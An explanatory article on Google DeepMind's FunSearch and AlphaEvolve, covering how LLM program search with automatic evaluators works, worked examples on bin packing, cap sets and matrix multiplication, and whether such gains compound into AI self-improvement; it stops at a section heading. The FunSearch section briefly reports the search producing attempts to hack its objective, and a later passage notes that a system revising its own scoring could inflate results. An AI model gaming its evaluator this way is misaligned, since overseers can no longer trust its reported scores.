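# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as a route to AI self-improvement: how the search works and how far its gains compound

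## The idea of search with a language model and an evaluator

Google DeepMind built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for better programs by trial and error. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) described a more general successor. In each system, a language model writes programs, and a separate piece of code called the evaluator runs each program and returns one or more scores without a human judging it. The best programs then go back to the language model as material for its next attempt.

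Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's programs in its data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses to propose new programs. AlphaEvolve is therefore a working example of AI helping to improve AI, and it raises the question of how far such a process can sustain itself.

### The loop in a toy example

The method suits problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In one packing problem, for example, items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each item into a box before the next arrives, using as few boxes as possible. Good rules for choosing the box are hard to devise, but scoring a rule only requires counting the boxes used.

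Suppose a box holds 10 units and items come in whole sizes from 2 to 6. The evaluator is a short script that feeds a fixed list of 1,000 items to a candidate program that the language model has proposed, then counts the boxes the program uses. The items add up to 4,000 units, so no rule can use fewer than 400 boxes. The search starts from a simple rule called first fit and runs for three rounds. The scores below are invented.

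| Round | Rule for placing an item | Boxes used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first box with enough room (first fit) | 430 |
| 1 | The box with the least room where the item still fits (best fit) | 421 |
| 1 | The box with the most room | 452 |
| 2 | Best fit if at most 1 unit would stay free, otherwise the box with the most room | 413 |
| 2 | A program that crashes | no score |
| 3 | Best fit only if the item fills the box exactly, otherwise the box with the most room | 409 |
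| 3 | The same rule, but tolerating up to 3 free units | 419 |

In each round, the language model receives a prompt containing the best rules so far and writes new ones. The evaluator runs and scores them. The system stores the ones that worked, and the next prompt draws on the best of these. In round 3, for instance, the prompt contains best fit, which used 421 boxes, and the round 2 rule, which used 413, and the model varies the part that differs between them.

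A small example shows why the winning rule works. Two boxes are open, one with 5 units free and one with 7, and items of size 4, 5 and 3 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 4 into the first box, leaving a 1-unit gap that no item can fill. The 5 then goes into the second box, and the 3 needs a new box. The winning rule puts the 4 into the second box, so the 5 and the 3 then fill both boxes exactly. The rules that FunSearch evolved for this problem are similar. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that these rules use the fullest box only when the fit is very tight.

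The language model can be wrong most of the time without harming the search, because the evaluator filters out the failures and the store of programs keeps the successes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". But the evaluator has to give graded scores. If it had reported only whether a rule had reached 400 boxes, every row of the table would have failed, and the search would have had nothing to build on.

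The search also produces a rule, not just one good packing, so people can reuse it on new items. The rule may do worse on those items, because part of its score may come from quirks of the 1,000 items in the list. Engineers check for this with a held-out test, which scores the finished program on data that wasn't used in the search.

### Language models, chips, kernels and heuristics

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function that can have billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a stretch of text. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same training on large collections of code produces models that can write working functions. The model writes a program by predicting one token after another. Since the system picks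 each token partly by chance, one prompt can yield the many different candidates that a search needs.

Training and running such a model both mostly involve multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Companies do this on accelerator chips, which perform many arithmetic operations at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google also designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one of these chips.

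A heuristic is a short rule that gives good but not provably best decisions. The packing rules above are heuristics, and kernels need them too. A chip cannot hold two large matrices close to its arithmetic units at once, so the kernel splits the work into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the hardware. Novikov and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally either ran a new search for every shape or wrote a tile-choosing rule by hand, which is slow expert work. A program search can write this rule instead, because the evaluator only has to run the kernel on a real chip and time it. Google's data centres match the toy example more closely. The boxes are machines, the items are computing jobs, and each job takes up both processor capacity and memory.

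### Ancestors

Both the loop and the automatic scoring existed before 2023. Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* defines genetic programming as a technique for discovering programs automatically using the principles of Darwinian evolution. The computer keeps a population of programs, scores them, and breeds the better ones. Mutation replaces a random part of a program with new random code, and crossover swaps parts between two parents. These operations are the method's weakness, because a person has to decide in advance which functions, variables and changes the search may use, and a random edit to working code usually breaks it.

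Superoptimization arose from a different goal, making machine code shorter. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one matched the behaviour of a given piece of code. An early version used logic to prove each match and managed about 40 candidates a second, enough to search sequences of up to three instructions. Massalin then replaced the proof with a quick test on a few well-chosen inputs, which raised the speed to 50,000 candidates a second and the searchable length to about a dozen instructions. For the function that returns the sign of a number, the compiler produced nine instructions, clever programmers needed six, and the search found a version with four. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and searching up to a dozen instructions took several hours.

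*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) replaced exhaustive search with random changes to a program, guided by a cost function that combined correctness and speed. The system, STOKE, could not guarantee the shortest program, but it handled longer programs, and its output matched or beat that of a standard compiler at full optimization. Novikov and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in this line of work and call it a superoptimization agent.

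The most similar DeepMind system is AlphaTensor. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for a matrix multiplication method into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array and corresponds to one multiplication of numbers in the final method. A player who reduces the array to zeros has found a correct method, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the best known method had needed 49 multiplications since Volker Strassen's work of 1969. AlphaTensor found one with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. The guarantee of correctness is a strength, but the game can represent only matrix multiplication and operations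 of similar algebraic form, which excludes problems such as finding a scheduling rule.

### What changed when a language model made the mutations

A language model trained on code has learned the kinds of changes that programmers make, so nobody has to write a list of allowed mutations. Lehman and colleagues compared such a model with conventional random mutation on a small function that reports whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and one wrong constant) and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with all five present it produced no repair in 100,000 trials. A small language model, trained on recorded code changes and the messages programmers had attached to them, was able to fix all five.

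That experiment shows that a model can make several coordinated edits at once. It is weak evidence of invention, because misnamed variables are common in any archive of code changes. A second experiment by the same group is more relevant to invention. Starting from one mediocre handmade design, their system generated hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's original training.

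Proposals became better but took far more computation to produce. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model to get its results, while Massalin's program could have tested a million candidates in 20 seconds. The new searches do better because a much larger share of their candidates are worth testing. They can also work in ordinary programming languages, and their prompts can include a description of the problem or the scores of earlier attempts, which random mutation cannot use.

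Developers have since expanded the mutation step further. In AVO, a system NVIDIA presented in March 2026, a coding agent replaces the single request to a model. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, the agent can read documentation, run benchmarks and diagnose its own failures before it submits one new candidate.

### When the results feed back

A self-improvement channel is a route by which an AI system's output makes that system or its successors better or cheaper. For example, if such a search finds a faster kernel for training language models, the next model may cost less to train, and that model may then write the next round of candidates. Most uses of the search don't affect the search itself. A better packing rule for a warehouse, for instance, doesn't change the language model.

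Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement of the system, reported that the system had made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described it as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs, and the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, spoke of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Novikov and colleagues had been more restrained in 2025, calling the gains moderate and estimating that each feedback cycle takes months.

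Cheaper training leads to a better model only if people at Google choose to spend the savings on more training or more research.

The process may also be bounded, a word with two easily confused senses. One concerns who sets the standard for improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the method of improvement and has no fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind.

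AlphaEvolve belongs there as well, although it does not fit perfectly, because one of its options lets the language model alter part of the system by rewriting the instructions in its own prompts. Engineers still write the evaluator, and a candidate that runs slowly scores badly whatever the prompt contained. In the packing example, an open-ended system could stop counting boxes and score its rules by a different measure of its own. With a fixed count, 409 boxes is plainly better than 421. Once the system can revise the measure, a rising score might come from better packing or from an easier test, and an observer needs other evidence to tell which.

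The gains may also be bounded in size, either because they are small or because they run out. The best rule in the table uses 409 boxes, and no rule can use fewer than 400, so future searches can save at most nine more boxes in total. Lehman and colleagues noted the same pattern in systems built to keep inventing indefinitely, all of which had slowed and eventually stopped producing anything new.

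Gains can be large even when the evaluator is fixed. "Train a model of this quality for less money" is a fixed standard that could leave room for improvement for many years. A system that was free to rewrite its own criteria could still run out of good ideas.

### Stacking and compounding

Even large and lasting gains can accumulate in two ways. In the first, called stacking, gains build on one another while the rate of finding new ones stays the same. Suppose a training run costs 100 units and a search finds a 10% saving every six months. The cost falls to 90, then 81, then 72.9, and after three years and six savings it is about 53. The savings multiply because each applies to the cost left by the earlier ones, but the seventh takes as long to find as the first.

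If each saving also speeds up the search, so that every round takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three rounds take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months. The search completes two rounds in the first year and four in the third. After three years it has made eight savings and the cost is about 43. Gains compound in this way when they make later gains larger or quicker to find. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s proposal of an "intelligence explosion" rests on the idea that each improvement might ease the next. Taken literally, this example fits infinitely many rounds into the first five years, so in practice something has to slow the search down, such as savings that get harder to find or tests that take a fixed time to run.

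After three years, the two cases differ by only 10 units out of the original 100. A falling cost curve is therefore weak evidence of compounding, since stacking produces one too. A more direct test is whether the search finds improvements of a given size faster than before, for the same money and human effort.

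## FunSearch, the first test case

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and replaced it with AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Newer constructions have since passed FunSearch's best mathematical bound, but it is still the simplest complete example of the loop, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed enough of the code for a reader to follow every step. They also reported that the choice of language model made little difference, which matters a good deal for self-improvement.

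Codey, a Google code-writing model, generated the candidates. It was built on PaLM 2, a forerunner of Gemini, and the researchers did not train it further on their problems.

### The cap set problem

The main test was a problem in pure mathematics. A point in n dimensions is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Points are added digit by digit, wrapping round after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a set of points in which no three different points add up to all zeros. Geometrically, this means that no three points lie on a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other.

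In two dimensions there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any fifth point completes a line. For example, 22 forms a line with 00 and 11, because the three add up to 33, which wraps round to 00. Four is the largest possible size in two dimensions, but mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. Eight dimensions have 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set before FunSearch had 496 of them, according to Davis's sceptical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024).

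### One pass through the loop

A person starts by writing the evaluator and a program skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed. The cap set skeleton goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. The evaluator then counts the chosen points. FunSearch evolves only the short function that assigns the priorities. Because the skeleton skips any point that would complete a line, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set and a usable score.

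The first priority function returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in counting order, so it collects exactly the points that have no coordinate equal to 2. In eight dimensions there are 2⁸ = 256 such points, about half the old record.

To improve on this, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from the program database and places them in a prompt as priority_v0 and priority_v1, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ends with the header of priority_v2, without a body. A model trained to continue code writes four versions of the missing function for each prompt. The numbering suggests that the new function should improve on the first two. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little.

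The evaluator runs each version in a sandbox that blocks internet access and limits memory. In the cap set search, it stops any program still running after 30 seconds. Programs that crash, run out of time or return invalid output are discarded. A program can pass these checks and still be useless. Alexander Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, recalled in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the search also produced attempts to hack the objective.

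Each surviving program goes into one of ten islands, which are populations that evolve separately from the same starting program. Both examples in a prompt come from one island, and the new programs return to it. An island can get stuck when small changes to its programs no longer improve them. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This moves the emptied islands' share of the computation to more promising programs while keeping the populations separate.

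Within an island, the system groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. T starts at 0.1. If s is the size of a cap set, a group one point ahead of another is then about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to be drawn. The temperature falls towards zero as the island fills, and resets after every 30,000 programs. The system then draws a program at random from the chosen group, favouring shorter ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this preference helps because good solutions to such problems tend to have structure that a short program can express. One of their programs generates a set of more than 200,000 points in a few lines of code.

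Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of FunSearch mattered by removing them one at a time on a related problem and running each version five times. The full system found a complete solution in two runs, and a version with one example per prompt found it in one. The versions without a skeleton, without evolution or with a single island never found it. The difference between two runs and one means little, so the average scores are better evidence. They fell furthest when the researchers removed the skeleton or evolution.

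### What it found about cap sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, though only four of 140 runs reached that size. Earlier records in high dimensions came from elaborate combinations of smaller cap sets, whereas FunSearch's program built this one directly.

The researchers could also read the program. It gave a point a different priority depending on whether digits in mirrored positions matched, and they used this clue to describe the whole set as four blocks of 128 points. The description closely resembles that of the Hill cap, the 112-point set known to be the largest possible in six dimensions.

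Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. Its size is roughly Cⁿ, and before FunSearch the constant C was known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756. To raise the lower bound, researchers look for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch's first recipe raised the bound to 2.2184. The team then noticed that the winning program treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the priority unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with that symmetry. This much smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202.

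So more than four fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code and changed the search. Davis calls this exchange the most interesting part of the project and credits it almost entirely to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who co-wrote the FunSearch paper.

FunSearch did better than a standard constraint solver on admissible sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours on each of five cases, and without handwritten hints it solved only the smallest. FunSearch solved four of the five without hints, and all five once it had the symmetry.

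*X-evolve* (2025), another search driven by a language model, raised FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 to 2.2203. In November 2026 Lu, in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that C is greater than 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on the previous one. Lu did this by letting the building blocks contain lines, which the traditional constructions had ruled out. A search limited to finding better admissible sets could not have tried this, because the people who set it up had already fixed the kind of construction.

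### Bin packing

FunSearch's other main test was the packing problem from the toy example. In the OR-Library benchmarks (OR1 to OR4 below), a bin holds 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. The search started from the best-fit rule and used 20 generated lists of 120 items each for training. The researchers chose the rule that did best on separate lists of 250 items, then ran it on the public benchmarks. They evolved another rule for item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads.

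The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. That minimum assumes the packer sees every item in advance, so a rule that places items as they arrive generally cannot reach it.

| Test lists | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
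| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The best rule for the OR lists scores each bin by how much room it would have left after taking the item. If some bin would have 7 units or fewer left, the rule picks one of the tightest fits, much as best fit does. Otherwise, it favours bins with a lot of room left. It gives its lowest score to leftovers of 8 or 9 units and its highest, among these looser fits, to leftovers above 21.

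Suppose an item of 60 arrives and three bins have 70, 78 and 100 units free. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. The second bin would be left with a gap of 18, which is also too small to use. FunSearch's rule chooses the third, leaving 40 units free for a later item. If a fourth bin had 62 units free, FunSearch's rule would choose that one and waste only 2.

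The Weibull rule is much harder to read. One of its steps subtracts the previous bin's score in the list from each bin's score, which has no obvious meaning for packing. Programs are easier to inspect than neural networks, but some evolved programs are still hard to understand.

FunSearch beat both standard rules in all ten runs on the Weibull problem, with an average excess of 0.44% on the lists of 10,000 items. The tests used new items and longer lists, so the rules had not merely memorised their training data. But the test items followed the same size distribution as the training items, and the OR rule's thresholds suit problems where no item is smaller than 20. First fit and best fit are not tailored to any size distribution, so part of FunSearch's lead comes from comparing a tailored rule with general ones. Tailoring is still useful to anyone with a steady workload, and Google later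 used AlphaEvolve on a related packing problem, assigning jobs to machines.

### Costs and limits

Finding one of the harder admissible sets took about two million samples from the language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating such a run with an open model would take 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers two days and cost $800 to $1,400. Finding a 512-point cap set took 35 runs on average. If those runs cost about the same, each success cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000.

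FunSearch tests so many candidates that each test has to be quick. The time limit was 30 seconds for cap sets, two minutes for admissible sets and five minutes for bin packing. Novikov and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 minutes on one processor. Testing two million candidates at an hour each would take a single machine 228 years, so FunSearch could hardly have tested ideas that required training even a small neural network, which ruled out much of the work of improving AI.

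The programs were also small. Novikov and colleagues describe FunSearch as evolving a single Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines, against a single score. The skeleton supplied the rest of the code, and the choice of skeleton could change the result. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians and tried it on another puzzle, placing as many points as possible on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. With a skeleton that added points in order of priority, the evolved functions beat random priorities. But when the skeleton started from a full grid and removed points, a task they regard as mathematically equivalent, random removal beat the evolved functions on average.

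### Whether a better model would have helped

In a later comparison of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues state that FunSearch used small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. If that had remained true of this kind of search, the self-improvement loop would have lacked its most important link, which is that larger models improve the search.

That link is the step from a better model to better candidates. Without it, the model could improve for years while the search kept finding things at the same rate. Cheaper computing would still help a little, since the same money would buy more samples from the same model. Google's savings could then add up, but better models would not make the next saving easier to find.

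The published evidence for the finding was thin. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran Codey and StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), five times each on the same admissible set problem. Codey found the complete set twice and StarCoder never did, although StarCoder still beat the previous bound on C. If the two models were equally good, there would be a 22% chance that both successes came from Codey. Some language model was clearly necessary, since random mutations never caught up, even after more than 50 million programs.

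Ellenberg's group later ran a broader comparison of seven models available in early 2025. Each model had eight runs per problem, with the same token allowance. The table shows their results for the eight-dimensional cap set and the triangle puzzle on a 64 × 64 grid.

| Model | Cost per run | Cap set, average | Cap set, best | Triangle puzzle, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $20 | 388 | 397 | 89.3 |
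| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $8 | 382 | 396 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $3 | 368 | 394 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.88 | 375 | 392 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Tiny | $0.80 | 387 | 448 | 88.5 |
| Codestral Mamba | $0.50 | 390 | 448 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 348 | 379 | 86.6 |
| Best known | | | 512 | 110 |

Ellenberg and colleagues conclude that a model's cost had little to do with its success. The cap set results fit this conclusion, since two of the cheapest models produced the best sets. On the triangle puzzle, average scores rise almost in order of price, but the lowest and highest differ by less than three points. Price is also only a rough guide to ability. Every run was tiny by FunSearch's standards, which may explain why none produced a cap set near 512 in size, even though the record-breaking program may have been in some models' training data.

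Longer runs did not make up the difference. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Ellenberg and colleagues found that eight short runs costing $4 in total did better than a single $25 run on two of their three problems and no worse on the third. They suspect the model relies too heavily on its own earlier programs, which fill the prompt. This result comes from one model, the weakest on average in the table. If it holds more widely, longer searches would bring little, and the savings from cheaper computing would be better spent on many separate short ones.

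The results were probably flat because FunSearch gave a strong model so little to work with. Davis objects that the model never learns what problem it is solving and receives only two versions of a subroutine and a request for a third. This is slightly overstated, because a comment in the printed cap set code mentions the cap set. But the prompt contained neither the skeleton nor the scores, and the answer was only a few lines long, so knowledge of mathematics or skill at planning a large program would have helped little.

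Davis also saw essentially no reason to think that FunSearch or any related technique would help with society's pressing scientific and engineering problems. AlphaEvolve's use in Google's data centres counts against that forecast, at least for engineering. AlphaEvolve gives the model whole files to edit and far more information in the prompt than FunSearch did, and Novikov and colleagues report that its results do improve when the underlying model is better.

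## How AlphaEvolve works and what each part contributes

AlphaEvolve repeats FunSearch's cycle on a larger scale and can spend hours testing a single candidate. Novikov and colleagues described the system in a May 2025 white paper, when it ran on Gemini 2.0.

### One pass through the loop

The user first writes a starting program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The program has to run, but a marked block can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator, usually a Python function named `evaluate`, scores each program, and higher scores are better.

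*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

In pseudocode, with simplified names, the search then runs like this:

```
repeat:
    parent, examples = database.sample()
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, examples)
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
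    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    database.add(child, scores)
```

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one pass with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The system samples a program to improve, called the parent, whose network classifies 86.2% of images correctly. It also samples an earlier program that reached 79.6%, as inspiration. The prompt contains the code and scores of both programs, followed by a request to improve the parent.

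The model outputs a comment that the network has only three blocks of layers and could be larger, along with two proposed edits. One adds two more blocks, and the other changes the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's numbers during training. Each edit contains an exact copy of the lines to remove and the lines to replace them with. The system finds the old lines in the parent program and replaces them to produce the child program. The evaluator trains the new network and measures its accuracy, and the system stores the child in the database with its scores. For very short programs, the user can have the model write out the whole block of code instead.

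Two models write the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so more ideas can be tested in a given time. Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but more capable, and occasionally produces a better suggestion.

### Prompts that evolve

AlphaEvolve's prompt contains earlier programs and their scores, and can also include instructions, equations, code snippets and whole research papers. The user can supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the system picks among them at random to vary the replies.

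AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of the prompt. In an extra step, the language model suggests instructions and background for later prompts. These suggestions have their own database and evolve alongside the programs. Presumably an instruction survives when it leads to programs that score well, though Novikov and colleagues do not state the rule.

### The program database

A search that always builds on its highest-scoring program soon fills up with near copies of it. FunSearch countered this by evolving separate populations, called islands. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into cells by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell.

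Suppose the packing search from the toy example sorted its rules by length, with one cell for rules under 10 lines and another for longer ones. The short cell holds a rule that uses 421 boxes, and the long cell holds one that uses 409. A new short rule that uses 419 boxes replaces the 421 rule, even though it uses 10 more boxes than the best rule overall. The search discards a new long rule that uses 415 boxes, because the long cell already holds a better one. The new short rule stays available as a parent, and a later edit to it may produce a better rule that edits to the long rule would not.

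*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Novikov and colleagues say that a combination of MAP-Elites and islands inspired their database, but they do not list the features or the number of islands.

### Many candidates at once

AlphaEvolve starts new passes before earlier ones finish. A controller runs many language model requests and evaluations at the same time, and a step pauses only when it needs a result that is not ready. This asynchronous design is meant to test as many ideas as possible within the search budget, even if any single idea takes longer.

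AlphaEvolve must still wait for the evaluator to score a child before using it as a parent, so a chain of successive improvements takes at least as long as its evaluations combined. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute hours on each candidate. On a single machine, 15 such evaluations in a row would take about two months. If the work in each evaluation divides evenly among 100 machines, all 15 would take 15 hours. AlphaEvolve therefore spreads long evaluations over many machines where the task allows it.

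### Differences from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the typical behaviour of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function | A whole file |
| Length of that code | 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
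| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores and background |
| Scores to improve | One | One or several |
| Effect of stronger models | No benefit | Better results |

The smaller number of samples matters most for AI research, because it makes slow tests practical. If each test takes an hour, 5,000 candidates would take one machine seven months, or 100 machines about two days, whereas FunSearch's millions would take one machine centuries. A search with thousands of candidates can therefore train a small neural network for each one. Language model costs fall by less than the sample counts suggest, because each sample now comes from a larger model reading a much longer prompt.

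Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so showing the model a mix of them leads to more varied proposals.

### Why multiplying 4 × 4 matrices took 49 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of ordinary multiplications needed to multiply two matrices. For 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the schoolbook method computes each of the four entries of the product C from two multiplications, for example c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. That makes eight in total. Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of them, as written out by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, are:

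p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is c₁₂ because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The saving comes from using results more than once. p₃ is also used to compute c₂₂, and p₅ is also used to compute c₁₁.

AlphaTensor's game board was a three-dimensional array called a tensor, which lets the search for such methods be written as a single equation. One axis lists the entries of A, another those of B and the third those of C. The cell Tᵢⱼₖ contains 1 if the product of the i-th entry of A and the j-th entry of B is a term in the k-th entry of C, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the array has 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1.

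Now take one multiplication in a method like Strassen's. It multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries, with weights uᵢ, by a weighted sum of B's entries, with weights vⱼ. The method then adds the result to the entries of C with weights wₖ. This contributes uᵢvⱼwₖ to each cell of the array, a pattern that mathematicians call a rank-one tensor. A method with r multiplications is correct exactly when its r patterns add up to the target:

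Tᵢⱼₖ = u⁽¹⁾ᵢv⁽¹⁾ⱼw⁽¹⁾ₖ + … + u⁽ʳ⁾ᵢv⁽ʳ⁾ⱼw⁽ʳ⁾ₖ

The rank of the tensor is the smallest r that makes this possible, so it equals the smallest number of multiplications. Finding it is very hard, even for 3 × 3 matrices. Alhussein Fawzi, one of the leaders of the AlphaTensor project, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that there are more possible algorithms for that size than atoms in the universe. When the white paper came out, the best known method for 3 × 3 matrices used 23 multiplications, and nobody knew whether fewer would be enough.

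Strassen's method for multiplying two matrices, A and B, always keeps the factor from A before the factor from B, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix splits into four 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes seven block multiplications. Each of these takes seven ordinary multiplications, which gives 49 instead of the schoolbook 64. Larger matrices need more levels of splitting, and small savings build up. A method with 48 multiplications saves only 2% over Strassen's 49 on 4 × 4 matrices, but about 12% when used six levels deep on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

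### How AlphaEvolve reached 48

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the 48 steps, rather than having the language model write them down directly. Users can also evolve a solution directly, or a function that constructs one, as FunSearch did for cap sets. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a constructor function suits highly symmetric solutions, while evolving a search program works better for irregular ones.

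The starting program uses a standard method that resembles neural network training. It starts with random weights u, v and w, measures how far the sum of the patterns is from the target, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Because the resulting method has to be exact, the evaluator rounds each weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result.

The evaluator scores a candidate program by running it on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it records the fewest multiplications reached and the share of starting points that reached that number. The share lets the search make progress even without a new record, because a program that reaches 49 multiplications more often than its parent counts as better.

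The program that found the 48-multiplication algorithm came from 15 mutations. They changed the optimizer, the starting weights, the measure of error and the range of settings to try. For example, the new program adds random noise that fades during the run, and it penalises weights that are far from a whole or half number. Novikov and colleagues call the changes highly non-trivial. Most of them individually resemble familiar numerical optimisation tricks, so the achievement seems to be finding a combination that worked.

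The 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers. The researchers probably made that choice, because the code that AlphaEvolve replaced already stored the weights as complex numbers. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix multiplication sizes tested, improved on it for 14 and fell short for two. In the table, 3 × 4 × 7 means a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix.

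| Size | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Size | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 × 5 | 33 | 32 | 3 × 5 × 6 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 × 4 × 7 | 46 | 45 | 3 × 5 × 7 | 82 | 80 |
| 2 × 4 × 8 | 52 | 51 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2 × 5 × 6 | 48 | 47 | 4 × 4 × 5 | 62 | 61 |
| 3 × 4 × 6 | 56 | 54 | 4 × 4 × 7 | 87 | 85 |
| 3 × 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 | 4 × 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3 × 4 × 8 | 75 | 74 | 4 × 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |

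The improvements range from 1.3% to 4.5%. Other researchers found a 90-multiplication method for 4 × 5 × 6 at about the same time. The two failures, 4 × 4 × 9 and 6 × 6 × 6, were among the largest sizes, and the evolved programs often ran out of memory on anything bigger than 5 × 5 × 5.

### Whether it was the first improvement in 56 years

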